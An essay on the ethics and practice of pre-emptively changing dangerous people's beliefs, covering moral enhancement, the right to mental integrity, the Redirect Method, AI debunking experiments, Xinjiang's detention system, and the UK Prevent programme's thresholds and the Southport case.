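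Persson and Savulescu therefore recommended research into moral enhancement, which would strengthen people's altruism and sense of justice through education and, if scientists found safe methods, through drugs or genetic changes. In 2008 they suggested that safe enhancements should be "obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water", because the people who most needed them would be least likely to take them. Obligatory enhancement would preemptively influence everyone, including billions of people who would never have hurt anybody.

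They acknowledged that research on biomedical methods had barely begun, and they expected such methods to add to moral education, not replace it. They also conceded that the people who developed and used the methods would have the same moral faults the methods were supposed to correct.

The philosopher John Harris objected that altering people's emotions to make wrongdoing impossible would take away their freedom to choose what is right. He thought education and better reasoning were safer ways to improve conduct. Persson and Savulescu could answer that the victims of a global catastrophe would lose their freedom too, a point they developed with their imaginary "God Machine". That answer holds only if the enhancement would prevent the catastrophe.

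Enhancement would have to work on almost everyone. Suppose one person in a million, or 8,000 people worldwide, would use such a weapon, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in a given year. If enhancement reformed 99 per cent of them, 80 would remain, and the chance of at least one attack that year would still be about 98 per cent. Controls on the weapon could, without changing anyone's mind, cut each person's chance of success to one in a million, which would reduce the chance of an attack by any of the 8,000 to about 0.8 per cent a year.

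In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one still in the urn may be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he asked what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. He hypothesised that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and at cooperating globally, or human motives become much less varied.

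He listed four possible responses: restricting technological development, changing the range of people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He doubted that changing motives would be enough by itself, because a few unreformed people could still cause the disaster. He also warned that intensive surveillance or a world government could help a tyrant, and he did not conclude that, all things considered, anyone should introduce them.

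Changing everyone's motives fails Steel's test for a similar reason. A government that could do it might also make its subjects permanently obedient, or weaken the anger that leads people to resist oppression. The mere possibility of an irreversible catastrophe is therefore as much a reason to reject the programme as to adopt it. The programme also fails Gardiner's conditions, since it would take a great deal from people and guarantee nothing.

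Restricting the means of causing harm is usually easier to defend than intervening on beliefs. Bostrom suggested that laboratories could order synthetic DNA from a few closely monitored suppliers instead of owning the machines that make it. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make germs more dangerous, quotes a rule by Frida Kuhlau and colleagues that requires the scientific community to take precautions when there is "serious and credible concern" that legitimate biological materials, technology or knowledge threaten health or security. This duty falls on people who have chosen to work with dangerous things, and they can meet it through measures such as locking freezers and checking customers.

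Such controls would not help if anyone could make the weapon from household materials, as in Bostrom's example. The remaining choices would be mass surveillance, trying to influence everyone's motives, or accepting the danger, and nobody has shown that influencing motives would work. In a more ordinary case, a laboratory technician with access to a lethal virus starts posting that humanity ought to die out. His employer can suspend his access without knowing how likely he is to act and without changing his mind. He would lose some interesting work but would still be free to believe what he liked.

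## Matching the strength of the influence to the risk

An employer can suspend a technician's access to a virus without trying to change his opinions. Keeping a 17-year-old away from every kitchen knife is much harder, so the adults around him might try to change his beliefs instead. How far they may go depends on how dangerous he is and how the attempt would affect him.

### Six ways to change a mind

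| Influence | Can he refuse it? | Does he know about it? | Does it work through his reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public counter-argument | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Redirected search | He can close the page | He sees an advertisement but may not know its purpose | Yes, if he watches |
| Offered conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covert steering | No | No | Partly or not at all |
| Compulsory counselling | No | Yes | Yes, but under pressure |
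| Detention with re-education | No | Yes | Very little, if he must agree in order to leave |

Defenders of these methods require very different levels of risk. In Mill's view, arguing publicly against a belief is justified even when the belief poses no risk. The companies that redirect searches act on the phrase someone types, without estimating the chance that the person will be violent. Slobogin's sliding scale would require much less risk for offering a conversation than for a street stop, more for compulsory counselling than for a street stop, and a risk above 50 per cent for long detention.

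Covert steering has no agreed place on a scale that matches stronger influence to greater risk. If the only burdens counted were those people feel, the break-even rule would allow covert steering at a tiny risk, because people don't notice it. But in a thought experiment about a machine that alters minds, Persson and Savulescu reserve it for people about to commit a grave wrong.

### The right to mental integrity

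Suppose a police officer visits the 17-year-old and tells him that his posts worry her. He is frightened, and his mother cries. Suppose instead that the company that runs his video app stops showing him clips about the attackers without telling him, and within a month he has lost interest. Many people would think the second method is the worse way to treat him, even though it hurts nobody.

Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, describe two cases that may explain this reaction. A barista thinks a regular customer looks sad and slips a mild antidepressant into his coffee, which lifts his mood for a few hours. Another barista slips an asthma drug into the coffee of a customer who is wheezing. The two drugs interfere with the body to about the same degree, but giving the antidepressant seems more seriously wrong, or wrong in a different way.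 A plausible explanation is that people have a duty not to interfere with one another's minds, separate from their duty not to interfere with one another's bodies. A legal right to mental integrity would enforce that duty, although Douglas and Forsberg are not convinced that the law should recognize one.

The means of influence matter as well as the effect. Making someone retch by spiking their drink violates their body, but making them retch by telling a disgusting story does not. Douglas and Forsberg similarly doubt that a persuasive argument infringes mental integrity, even if it changes a great deal in the listener's mind.

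In 2014, the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel asked whether governments should be allowed to change people's beliefs and desires by a painless and physically harmless method. They answered "Obviously not", and inferred that people must have a right against it. Douglas and Forsberg think the inference is too quick, since such a power might be objectionable only because governments would usually do more harm than good with it. If that were the only objection, it would fail when someone's beliefs made them dangerous enough, whereas a right would be harder to outweigh.

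Bublitz's case for the right rests on control. Someone who hears an argument can question it before it affects what he believes, but a drug or an electric current in the brain gives him no such chance. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* (Ligthart, 2025) reports several objections to this distinction. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that what people see and hear also often changes them without engaging their judgement, and that these ordinary influences cause far more injustice than direct ones. The law does not draw this distinction either, since the European Court of Human Rights has found that publishing defamatory statements and sexual photographs of a person harmed his psychological integrity.

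That court protects mental integrity as part of the right to private life. States may limit this right by law if the limit is necessary and proportionate to an aim such as preventing crime, so a person's dangerousness can help justify a limit. But the protection of belief is absolute, and no level of danger can justify limiting it. If a state had ordered the secret change to the boy's video feed, a court that regarded the change as manipulation of his thoughts would have to forbid it however likely he was to kill someone, while a court that regarded it only as an interference with his mental integrity could take that likelihood into account.

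In *Protecting Minds* (2026), Douglas defines the right by how an influence works. It protects people against some actions that alter their minds through processes insensitive to reasons. Drugs given without consent are the clearest case, but he also includes subliminal images and the loot boxes in computer games, which condition players with unpredictable rewards. *The Mystery of Mental Integrity* similarly argues that the threat comes from bypassing people's rational capacities in ways that reliably alienate them from their own mental states.

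On this account the police officer's visit may be the milder intervention, although it hurts more. The boy knows who is trying to influence him and why, and he can tell her she is wrong, whereas the app's method gives him nothing to answer. This advantage largely disappears if she threatens him with consequences for his opinions. It is harder to judge a case in which the company secretly fills his feed with interviews with survivors. The interviews would give him reasons he could judge for himself, and the only thing he couldn't judge would be the choice of what he saw.

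In *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"* (2026), a blog post about the book, Douglas suggests that the seriousness of the wrong may also depend on how important the altered mental state is. A state can be important because many other mental states depend on it or because the person identifies with it. Removing a passing taste for violent clips would then be a smaller wrong than removing the 17-year-old's loyalty to the only group that has welcomed him. Douglas is unsure whether later effects count too, such as when someone secretly improves a man's mood and the man then develops a passion for model trains.

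### The Redirect Method

The Redirect Method uses advertising to reach people who search for extremist material. The Radicalisation Awareness Network's *The Redirect Method* (2023) describes its three components: a list of search terms, the advertisements they trigger, and the videos or other content the advertisements link to. Jigsaw, a sister company of Google, and Moonshot, a British company that works against violent extremism, piloted the method in 2015 and 2016. Moonshot has since used it in more than 39 countries, with a database of over a million keywords.

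Chicago Policy Review's *Can Online Ads Help Prevent Violent Extremism?* (2019) summarizes an evaluation by Todd Helmus and Kurt Klein of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Some advertisements led to playlists whose names, such as "Fight for Your Culture?" and "The Truth About Jihad", did not reveal their purpose. The videos featured former extremists, religious figures who opposed violence, and rebuttals of common extremist arguments. About 3.2 per cent of people who saw an advertisement against jihadist violence clicked on it, the same as the industry average, and 2.2 per cent clicked on those against the far right. Average viewing time ranged from 10 to 59 seconds, depending on the playlist.

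These figures show that the advertisements reached people, not that they changed anyone's mind. Helmus and Klein could not tell whether the videos had affected beliefs or behaviour, let alone violence. They suggested comparing what people posted before and after they clicked, or adding a telephone number so that viewers could ask to speak to a counsellor. The Radicalisation Awareness Network still lists measures such as clicks, viewing time and pages visited, and describes the result as a rigorous evaluation of impact. But a viewer who watches for 59 seconds may be reconsidering his opinions or trying to close the video.

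The titles also make the method less open than a public counter-argument. Someone who clicks on "Fight for Your Culture?" may expect a video that agrees with him. The deception is slight, because he can leave as soon as he notices the mistake. A title that stated the video's purpose would avoid the deception, but presumably fewer people would click on it.

### Conversations with an AI

Much better evidence exists about conversations that people knowingly have with an AI. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published two experiments in which an AI model argued with Americans about a conspiracy theory they believed. The effects were unusually large, at 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations.

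Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tried to find out why it works. Participants described a conspiracy theory and their reasons for believing it, then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The first study, with 1,290 people, changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The second, with 903 people, added a control group who discussed an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs.

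| Version | Fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| **First study** | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |
| **Second study** | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| One written message instead of a conversation | 11.8 |
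| Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

In the second study, the standard conversation had an effect of 0.88 standard deviations relative to the control group. Of the participants who began on the "true" side of the scale, 23 per cent finished on the "false" side, compared with 1.5 per cent of the control group. The conversation also worked on people who said most of their friends and family shared the belief, which matters for a boy whose whole forum agrees with him.

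Removing the facts weakened the effect far more than any other change. Telling people the AI's purpose did not detectably weaken it, although the first study could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points. This leaves much less excuse for secrecy, because someone with good evidence can apparently persuade people even after telling them what he is doing. Political persuasion may be different. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning helped participants resist when an AI then tried to change their attitudes.

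Conspiracy theories about recent events are harder to rebut because little evidence is available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested conversations within days of two shootings. One study, with 472 participants, followed the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and the other, with 1,042, followed the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both, belief fell about seven points more than in a control group, or just under 0.4 standard deviations.

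The evidence about lasting effects is mixed. Two months after the first experiment, a gunman hid near Trump on Trump's property. Participants who had argued with the AI about the earlier shooting had about half the odds of believing that most people would never learn the truth about the new incident. After the Kirk experiment, the conversation had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later attack on a Michigan church, but it slightly reduced belief in conspiracy theories in general.

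None of these experiments measured violence. The Kirk experiment came closest because it measured support for political violence, but the conversation had no effect on that support. Average support was about 12 in both the treatment group and the group that discussed something else, so there was little to reduce. Participants were also online survey volunteers, and people close to an attack may be less willing to talk to a machine that disagrees with them. The 17-year-old's admiration is also a value judgement. An AI can show him that the attackers killed children, but he may already know that and still think they were brave.

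### When influence costs almost nothing

Some people may think an AI conversation needs almost no threshold because it is inexpensive and mild. The break-even formula supports this view, since a lighter burden lowers the probability of violence that justifies an intervention. Suppose a conversation burdens each person by 0.01 units, a hundredth of the earlier figure for mentoring, and dissuades one in 50 would-be attackers. If an attack does 100,000 units of harm, the threshold is 1 in 200,000. A stranger with a 1 in 100,000 chance of committing an attack is above that threshold, so the formula justifies having the conversation with everyone.

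In a population of 10 million that includes 100 future attackers, the programme would prevent two attacks, or 200,000 units of harm. It would also impose 100,000 units of burden, almost all of it on 9,999,900 harmless people. The net gain of 100,000 units equals the harm of one attack, so it would disappear if the programme provoked a single attack. No feasible trial could rule out that possibility in advance.

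The figure of one attacker in 50 is also invented. Nobody knows how many attacks, if any, a 15-point fall in belief prevents. If it prevents none, even a conversation with no downsides would achieve nothing, however dangerous the person was.

For open conversations that people can refuse, the argument adds little to Mill, who already allowed persuasion at any level of risk. It matters more for covert influence, but it leaves out the wrong of violating someone's right to mental integrity. If secretly altering someone's beliefs wrongs him by only 1 unit, the same as the burden of the mentoring, the threshold rises to about 1 in 2,000. The 17-year-old's estimated risk of 1 in 20,000 would no longer justify influencing him covertly.

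Cheap interventions also give more power to whoever chooses which beliefs to change. A government that must pay for a mentor for each person has to decide who is dangerous enough to justify the expense, but one that can cheaply influence everyone doesn't. The Redirect Method began with violent extremism but now also targets disinformation and irregular migration, so it reaches people who are looking for a way across a border and aren't planning to attack anyone.

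Facts were important to Costello and colleagues' results, which is somewhat reassuring because it may be harder to talk people out of true beliefs than false ones. But their experiments compared conversations with and without factual arguments, and did not test whether invented evidence would have persuaded people equally well. The researchers also note that some conspiracies are real. If an AI had talked millions of people out of suspecting one of those, fewer people would have been left to uncover it.

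Another loss, which is harder to measure, is that officials might never learn that some of the opinions they were correcting were right if conversations with an AI replaced arguments between citizens. Sparrow argues in *Better Living Through Chemistry?* that a teacher who tries to improve a student's morals must be ready to justify what she teaches, and the student may change her mind with an argument. Sparrow is contrasting education with drugs, but an AI instructed to reduce a particular belief is also a poor substitute for the teacher. The boy can answer it, and it may concede a point, but the people who chose its goal won't hear his answer.

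### Counselling behind a locked door

Some governments combine counselling with detention. Singapore's Internal Security Act lets the government hold people without trial for up to two years at a time, and detainees receive religious and psychological counselling. In January 2021 the country's Internal Security Department announced that it had detained a 16-year-old boy who had planned to attack two mosques with a machete on the anniversary of the 2019 mosque shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand.

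He is about the same age as the 17-year-old and also admired an attacker, but he had chosen his targets, a date and a weapon. A state could therefore restrict him for what he had done, even under theories that forbid restricting people for their opinions alone. But if his release depends on whether officials think his outlook has improved, he has a strong reason to say it has. They may then be unable to tell whether he has changed his mind or is just saying what they want to hear.

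In Xinjiang, in western China, the authorities acted on far weaker evidence and on a far larger scale. The Xinjiang Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2019), dated June 2017 and leaked as part of the China Cables, describes a week of predictive policing. Between 19 and 25 June, the system notified officials in four southern prefectures of 24,412 "suspicious persons". Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", detained 706 as criminal suspects and put 2,096 under preventive surveillance. They listed another 5,508 as people they were temporarily unable to detain.

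In the English translation, the numbers of people flagged in each prefecture add up to 24,612, so at least one of those figures is wrong. The prefecture figures for "education and training" do add up to 15,683. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists had linguists and other experts verify the China Cables. In an official statement, China denied that any documents or orders existed for "so-called 'detention camps'". It described the places as vocational centres whose trainees could go home regularly, and said they had made Xinjiang much safer.

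The bulletin told officials to match the measure to the danger. The system attached tags to people, and officials were to choose between criminal detention, "education and training", interrogation and control according to how harmful the tags seemed. Someone with many tags, or whose associates had them, would face a harsher measure. But the bulletin gave no probability of violence and did not specify what harm each person might do. Even if as many as one in 100 of the people sent to "education and training" in one week would otherwise have committed serious violence, more than 15,500 of them would not have.

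The bulletin also reversed the presumption of harmlessness by treating missing information as a sign of danger. Officials had reported that some of the flagged people were dead, had moved away or had telephones registered in another name. The bulletin called cases that were hard to check "risks within risks" and demanded more effort to find the people. Even a public employee whose check revealed no problem had to explain himself to his employer and write a guarantee.

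### The God Machine

Xinjiang's system combined severe measures with poor prediction. By contrast, *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) describes the God Machine, an imaginary computer that predicts perfectly and intervenes as little as possible. It monitors everyone's thoughts and can alter them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. It acts only when someone is about to decide, or has just decided, to commit a grave wrong such as murder, torture or rape. The person then changes his mind or forgets the idea. The machine does not prevent petty theft or tax evasion, because interfering with freedom is bad in itself and only preventing a greater evil can justify it.

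Such a machine would remove most of the difficulties of setting a threshold. It would produce no false positives, and nobody would have to wait for clearer evidence while the danger grew. It would not influence a boy who would have looked at the knife and put it back, or the 17-year-old if he admired attackers all his life but never decided to become one.

Persson and Savulescu argue that people who never decide to commit a grave wrong would still act freely. They compare such people to someone who chooses to stay in a room without knowing that the door is locked. The lock plays no part in his decision. The machine does stop other people, but nobody has a right to commit murder. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the wider debate, quotes their view that any lost freedom "would be outweighed by the fact that there are no victims".

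Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, replies that people can lose a freedom without noticing. If a government secretly cancels someone's passport, he has lost something even if he never tries to travel. Harris also doubts that the machine would keep to its instructions. It might conclude that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and arrange for future children to have neither. A defender can avoid this second objection by stipulating that the machine never makes such a mistake, but the passport example does not depend on one.

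Sparrow's objection would also apply even if predictions were perfect. He uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave is still unfree, because he can do as he likes only while the master allows it. Everyone under the God Machine is in the same position, since a machine that can remove a plan to commit murder could remove any other plan.

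Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the machine's rules, which would give its subjects some control. But they would make the ban on killing and torturing innocent people permanent, and if members of the assembly were about to lift it, the machine would change their minds too. Few people want a parliament to be free to legalize torture, so this limit is hard to regret. But it would put the people who are supposed to control the machine under its control. Whoever wrote the permanent rules would have more power than any later voter, and could have made other rules permanent too.

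Perfect prediction also weakens the case for altering minds, because it would make gentler measures work better. Most planned attacks leave hours or weeks between the decision and the act. A machine that detected the decision could alert the police to the location or warn the intended victim, without changing the attacker's thoughts. An impulsive killing might leave no time for that. The only way to save the victim would then be to alter the killer's mind for a few seconds, and most people would probably choose to do it.

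## How the British Prevent programme applies a threshold

Britain's Prevent programme began in 2003 as part of the national counter-terrorism strategy, and aims to stop people becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism. It operates in England, Scotland and Wales. Officials cannot see the moment when a person decides to attack, so the programme relies on teachers, doctors and others to report people who worry them, often years before any attack. Its best-known component is Channel, through which local panels offer people mentoring and other help.

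*Lessons for Prevent* (Anderson, 2025) describes each step in detail. David Anderson, a barrister and member of the House of Lords, wrote the review as interim Prevent Commissioner after two people whose schools had referred them to Prevent went on to kill.

### From the classroom to the panel

Under the Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015, schools, colleges, health services, councils, prisons and other public bodies must take proper account of the need to keep people out of terrorism. The 17-year-old's teacher would first discuss his posts with the school's safeguarding lead. If they were still concerned, the school would send a referral form to the police. According to official guidance, an unnecessary referral is "far better" than missing someone who needs help.

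Counter-terrorism police then check their own records, and an officer decides whether to gather more information from the school and other agencies. If the evidence is strong enough, the officer sends the case to a Channel panel. The local council chairs the panel, whose members include police, social workers, teachers and health staff. Each decision has its own test.

| Decision | Who decides | Test |
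|---|---|---|
| Refer the person | A teacher, or anyone else | He "may be on a pathway that could lead to terrorism" |
| Gather information | Police | There is "reasonable suspicion that a Prevent issue is present (however minor)" |
| Send the case to a panel | Police | There are "reasonable grounds to believe" that he is "vulnerable to being drawn into terrorism" |
| Adopt the case | Panel | He is susceptible to radicalisation and at risk of being drawn into terrorism |
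| End support | Panel | The risk has fallen far enough, or has risen so far that the police should take over, or he does not consent |

The central legal test, in section 36 of the Act, determines when a case can be sent to a panel. Like the others, it sets no probability of violence and no period within which violence might happen. The harm it covers includes supporting terrorism as well as violence.

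"Reasonable grounds to believe" sets a standard of evidence but no minimum level of risk. An officer could have excellent grounds to believe that a lonely boy on a violent forum is vulnerable, even if the boy's chance of attacking anyone is 1 in 20,000. Anderson accepts that the risk from almost any individual is remote, and that only a tiny proportion of the people referred will ever engage in terrorism. He also points out that an extreme ideology is neither necessary nor sufficient for entry to the programme.

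Since September 2024 officers have recorded their judgements on a form called the Prevent Assessment Framework. According to the Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026), the form gives an overview of a person's susceptibility to radicalisation and their risk of committing or supporting terrorism. The police computer system adds a red, amber or green rating. An early evaluation found that practitioners' judgements of several factors varied significantly, which the form's designers expected of a new tool.

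If the panel adopts a case, it asks the person to consent to a support plan, or asks a parent or guardian if the person is under 18. The plan may include education, careers advice, mental health care or religious guidance. A mentor usually holds at least four to six sessions. The panel reviews the person's progress six and 12 months after support ends.

The 17-year-old's posts would probably pass the test for gathering information and might pass the test for a panel. The process would never require anyone to estimate his chance of hurting someone.

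### What happened to 10,293 referrals

The Home Office's latest statistics, *Individuals referred to Prevent* (2026), published on 6 August, cover the year to September 2025. Police received 10,293 referrals about 9,957 people, according to STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high*. That was 39 per cent more than in the previous year and the highest total since records began in 2015.

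Just over half of the referrals concerned children. Children aged 11 to 15 accounted for 3,655 referrals, and those aged ten or under for 393. Officials identified no ideology in 56 per cent of all referrals. Concern about the extreme right accounted for 20 per cent, Islamist extremism for 8 per cent, and fascination with extreme violence or mass killing for another 8 per cent.

Most cases never reached a panel, as ASIS International's *UK Extremism Intervention Program Saw Record Referrals in 2025* shows.

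| Stage | Cases | Share of referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | 10,293 | 100% |
| Panel discussion | 2,159 | 21% |
| Adoption by Channel | 1,810 | 18% |
| Consent to support | About 1,010 | 10% |

Only 7 per cent of the referrals with no identified ideology led to adoption. The overall share adopted rose from 11 per cent the year before, but a witness told a UK parliamentary committee that a change in method had affected recent figures. The 18 per cent also does not measure predictive value. A panel adopts people because it thinks they need support, and they may be no more likely to attack anyone than many of the people whose cases the police close.

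Many children whom schools refer to Prevent receive no support from it. The Children's Commissioner for England studied what happened to referrals from schools and colleges in 2024–25. Davies (2026) reports in *Violence-fixated children referred to Prevent, and then sent back again* that at least 65 per cent of these children went back to their education settings when the case closed, and that 93 per cent of those who went back had received no support from Prevent. So at least six in ten children referred by schools and colleges went back to the people who had asked for help without receiving any support from Prevent.

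That can be the right outcome if the child was harmless and the school could support him. But 71 per cent of referrals of children involved no clear ideology, and professionals linked many of them to exploitation, violent material online or needs other services had not met. A counter-terrorism officer may be right to close such a case even though the child still has the problem that worried his teacher.

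### Borderline cases

The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, found in *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026), published on 13 November, that panels were discussing more borderline cases as referrals rose and fewer of them involved a clear ideology. This increased the risk that local authorities would make inconsistent decisions. The auditors said the Home Office had not done enough to understand or respond to the pressure, and recommended that it agree "a unified view of case thresholds".

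The government had already completed a review of the thresholds in May 2025 and issued new guidance. Better guidance may help, but some of the disagreement probably comes from the legal test itself. Two panels can agree on everything a boy has said and done and still disagree about whether he is vulnerable, because "vulnerable" has no natural cut-off. One panel may take it to mean that he is lonelier than his classmates, and another that he has started to talk about using a knife.

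Overwork makes inconsistency worse. Anderson heard of panels that met two or three times a month to keep up, and of discussions cut from the recommended 30 minutes to 20. At one meeting he attended, each case got ten minutes. The Home Office underspent its Prevent budget by an average of 17 per cent a year over six years (Merrick, 2026, *Home Office halves counter-terrorism Prevent cash for councils*), so money was not the only constraint. Over the same period, it cut annual funding for priority councils from £9.5 million to £4.4 million, and the number of those councils from 45 to 27.

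The auditors found evidence that Prevent has a positive impact on people who receive support. They also said it is inherently difficult to prove that the programme reduces terrorism, so they declined to give their usual verdict on value for money. Both findings can be true, because a boy who gets a college place, treatment for depression and an adult who listens to him is better off even if he would never have attacked anyone. That is a good reason to offer help generously, but not a reason to require that he come to the attention of counter-terrorism police to get it.

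Anderson reports that panels judge most people who leave Channel to pose no further concern, though some have deceived their mentors.

### Three referrals before Southport

On 29 July 2024 Axel Rudakubana, aged 17, murdered three girls aged six, seven and nine with a kitchen knife at a children's dance workshop in Southport, in north-west England. He also seriously injured eight other girls and two adults. His school had referred him to Prevent three times when he was 13 and 14.

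| Referral | What the school reported | Why the police closed the case |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Searches for school shootings, graphic talk of violence, and an admission that he had taken a knife to his previous school ten times | No counter-terrorism concern, and other agencies were already supporting him |
| January 2021 | Social media posts about Colonel Gaddafi | No sign of an extremist ideology, and not enough for Channel |
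| April 2021 | A search for London Bridge and a strong interest in the IRA, MI5 and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict | No extreme views, no new concerns and enough support in place |

The last two reports would not look alarming on their own. The first was much more serious, and became more so within days, when on 11 December 2019 he went to his previous school, hit a pupil with a hockey stick and was found to have a knife in his bag. He reportedly told an officer that he had meant to finish the victim off with the knife. According to the notes, he also said that the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing was a good thing.

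A joint assessment team preferred to send the case to Channel, but the case officer and a supervisor chose a police-led partnership, in which the police manage a case with other agencies. Two officers visited him at home in January 2020. They noted no extremist views and wrote that he had intended violence against particular people, not the general public. The police closed the case that month, with no record that they had seen the contents of his devices or his search history at school. When the later referrals arrived, staff misspelled his surname on the system in two ways, and in February 2021 the supervisor could not find the earlier case.

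Tony Jenkyn, a former police officer, reviewed these decisions for the government within weeks of the attack. He found that officers had largely followed the policy of the time, but thought they might have given too much weight to the absence of an ideology and relied too heavily on an intelligence assessment designed for terrorism investigations. Counter Terrorism Policing stresses in *Southport attack Prevent learning review published* that the system "was not equipped to deal with emerging risks", and that the attacker had at least 15 contacts with public services.

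Anderson was less willing to blame the policy. In 2019 the police could close a case at the first assessment only if they had "reasonable grounds to believe that there are no Prevent concerns". He found it hard to see how this case could have met that condition. The Home Office and police had also told practitioners in a June 2019 letter that an obsessive interest in massacres might be a sign of vulnerability. He concluded that the police should have gathered more information, and was inclined to think that the case met the legal test for a panel.

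Sir Adrian Fulford, a retired judge, published the first report of his public inquiry on 13 April 2026 (Landmark Chambers, *Southport Inquiry Phase 1 Report Published*, 2026). He went further than Anderson, finding that all three referrals should have gone to a panel, given what counter-terrorism police should have known. Police Professional's *'Fundamental failure' by police and agencies to assess risk* reports that he also found a "disturbing lack of clarity" about which agency, if any, was in charge. Local police assumed that Prevent had taken the lead once the school made a referral.

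The clearest missed chance to stop the attack, which did not involve changing Rudakubana's beliefs, came in March 2022, when police found him on a bus with a knife and did not arrest him. Fulford concluded that if they had considered his history, they would have arrested him and discovered an al-Qaeda manual and ricin seeds, according to V2 Radio's *Axel Rudakubana's parents could have prevented Southport attack, inquiry finds*.

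It is much less certain that Channel would have stopped him. Nobody knows whether a panel would have adopted the case, whether his parents would have consented or whether a mentor would have had any effect. Anderson calls the last question a matter of "the purest speculation".

The threshold worked for the other killer in his review, Ali Harbi Ali, but the support that was supposed to follow failed. A school in Croydon referred Ali in 2014, and a Channel panel promptly adopted his case. The police commissioned seven mentoring sessions, but only one took place, and Ali hid his real beliefs during it. Nobody carried out the six-month review. Ali murdered the MP Sir David Amess in 2021.

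### Fascination with violence but no ideology

Rudakubana's case reopened a dispute about whom Prevent is for. William Shawcross, who reviewed the programme in 2023, doubted that it should take people with no clear ideology, because their violence would not legally count as terrorism. He knew of no terrorist attack in Britain by anyone with a mixed or unclear ideology. Anderson notes that, by this reasoning, Prevent was the right place for Ali but not for Rudakubana.

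Anderson recommended that Prevent should explicitly include people who are fascinated with extreme violence or mass killing. His case is strong if the aim is to protect potential victims, because an attacker without an ideological cause is no less dangerous to a child at a dance class. It is weaker if the aim is to change minds, because a boy who watches beheadings for excitement may hold no religious or racial doctrine for a mentor to dispute. Psychiatric care or keeping him away from knives might help more than argument.

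The number of such cases also depends heavily on who is there to notice them. Rennolds (2026), in *'Extreme right-wing' ideology drives surge in referrals to UK anti-terror scheme*, reports 286 referrals for fascination with violence between April and June 2025 and 183 in the next three months. The Home Office suggested that the summer holidays might explain the fall, presumably because teachers were not there to notice pupils' interest in violence.

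The inquiry's second phase will examine how the country manages people fixated on violence. In October 2026 Kate Dixon, a Department for Education official, told the inquiry that the present system was "not working" for schools (Lucas, 2026, *'Expanded' prevent system needed, says DfE boss*).

### Referrals that did harm

Critics of Prevent cite the case of a boy who was referred to the programme when he was 11. The Metropolitan Police kept his personal data for years after closing the case, and he had to go to court to challenge this. In 2020, when he was 16, the High Court ruled that the force had kept the data unlawfully.

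FE Week's *Statutory Prevent duty led to over reporting of referrals in colleges* reports a commission's conclusion that the legal duty had led to over-reporting. The commission described acute concerns that counter-terrorism powers were being used against behaviour that was "harmful but not terrorist". It also found that staff used Prevent because no other system existed for young people with complex needs, and that even some of the people Channel adopted posed no real risk of radicalisation.

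Rights & Security International, a campaign group that investigated the police's Prevent database, found that the police were willing to "undermine" the "status or credibility" of people referred to Prevent, including children, and to limit their activity, even when the police did not suspect them of breaking the law. This is evidence of what the police thought permissible, but not of how often they did it. If they did it secretly to the 17-year-old, officials could no longer claim that everything done to him under the programme was voluntary.

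Anderson is sceptical of much of the criticism. He writes that some press stories about absurd referrals are true, but that one of the best known was highly misleading and still spread around the world. He also thinks that campaign groups, academics and UN bodies too often rely on one another's claims. He cites a 2020 survey which found that 80 per cent of British Muslims supported the programme, with or without reservations, when researchers described it neutrally.

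Public statistics do not show how many referrals are wrongful. Referrals without an ideology cannot all be counted as errors, because they include Rudakubana's. A teacher's referral can also be reasonable at the time and still hurt a harmless child. Needless referrals receive less official scrutiny than missed attackers. An inquiry sat for months to establish how the system missed one killer, while a family whose child was needlessly referred has to make its own case.

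### What a lower threshold would have cost

Anderson's figures give a rough idea of how many more people Channel would have taken on if its threshold had been low enough to be certain of including Rudakubana. In 2019–20, the year of his first referral, police in England and Wales received 3,203 referrals of people with a mixed, unstable or unclear ideology. Channel adopted 127 of them, about 4 per cent. Adopting the rest would have added 3,076 cases to a programme that took on about 700 people in total that year.

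Suppose one of those 3,076 people would otherwise murder three children, and mentoring would have a one-in-five chance of dissuading that person. Three murders count as 16,425 days of harm on the Cambridge index, so mentoring everyone would prevent an expected 3,285 days. If mentoring burdened each person as much as a day in prison, the total burden would be 3,076 days. The policy would roughly break even, and counting the injured children would make it look better.

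That result assumes that everyone accepts a mentor, that mentoring stays as good with the extra cases and that it never backfires. None of these assumptions is plausible. In the latest figures, about 44 per cent of adopted cases did not lead to consent. A programme more than five times as large would also have had less time for each person, which matters because Ali's case failed through poor follow-up.

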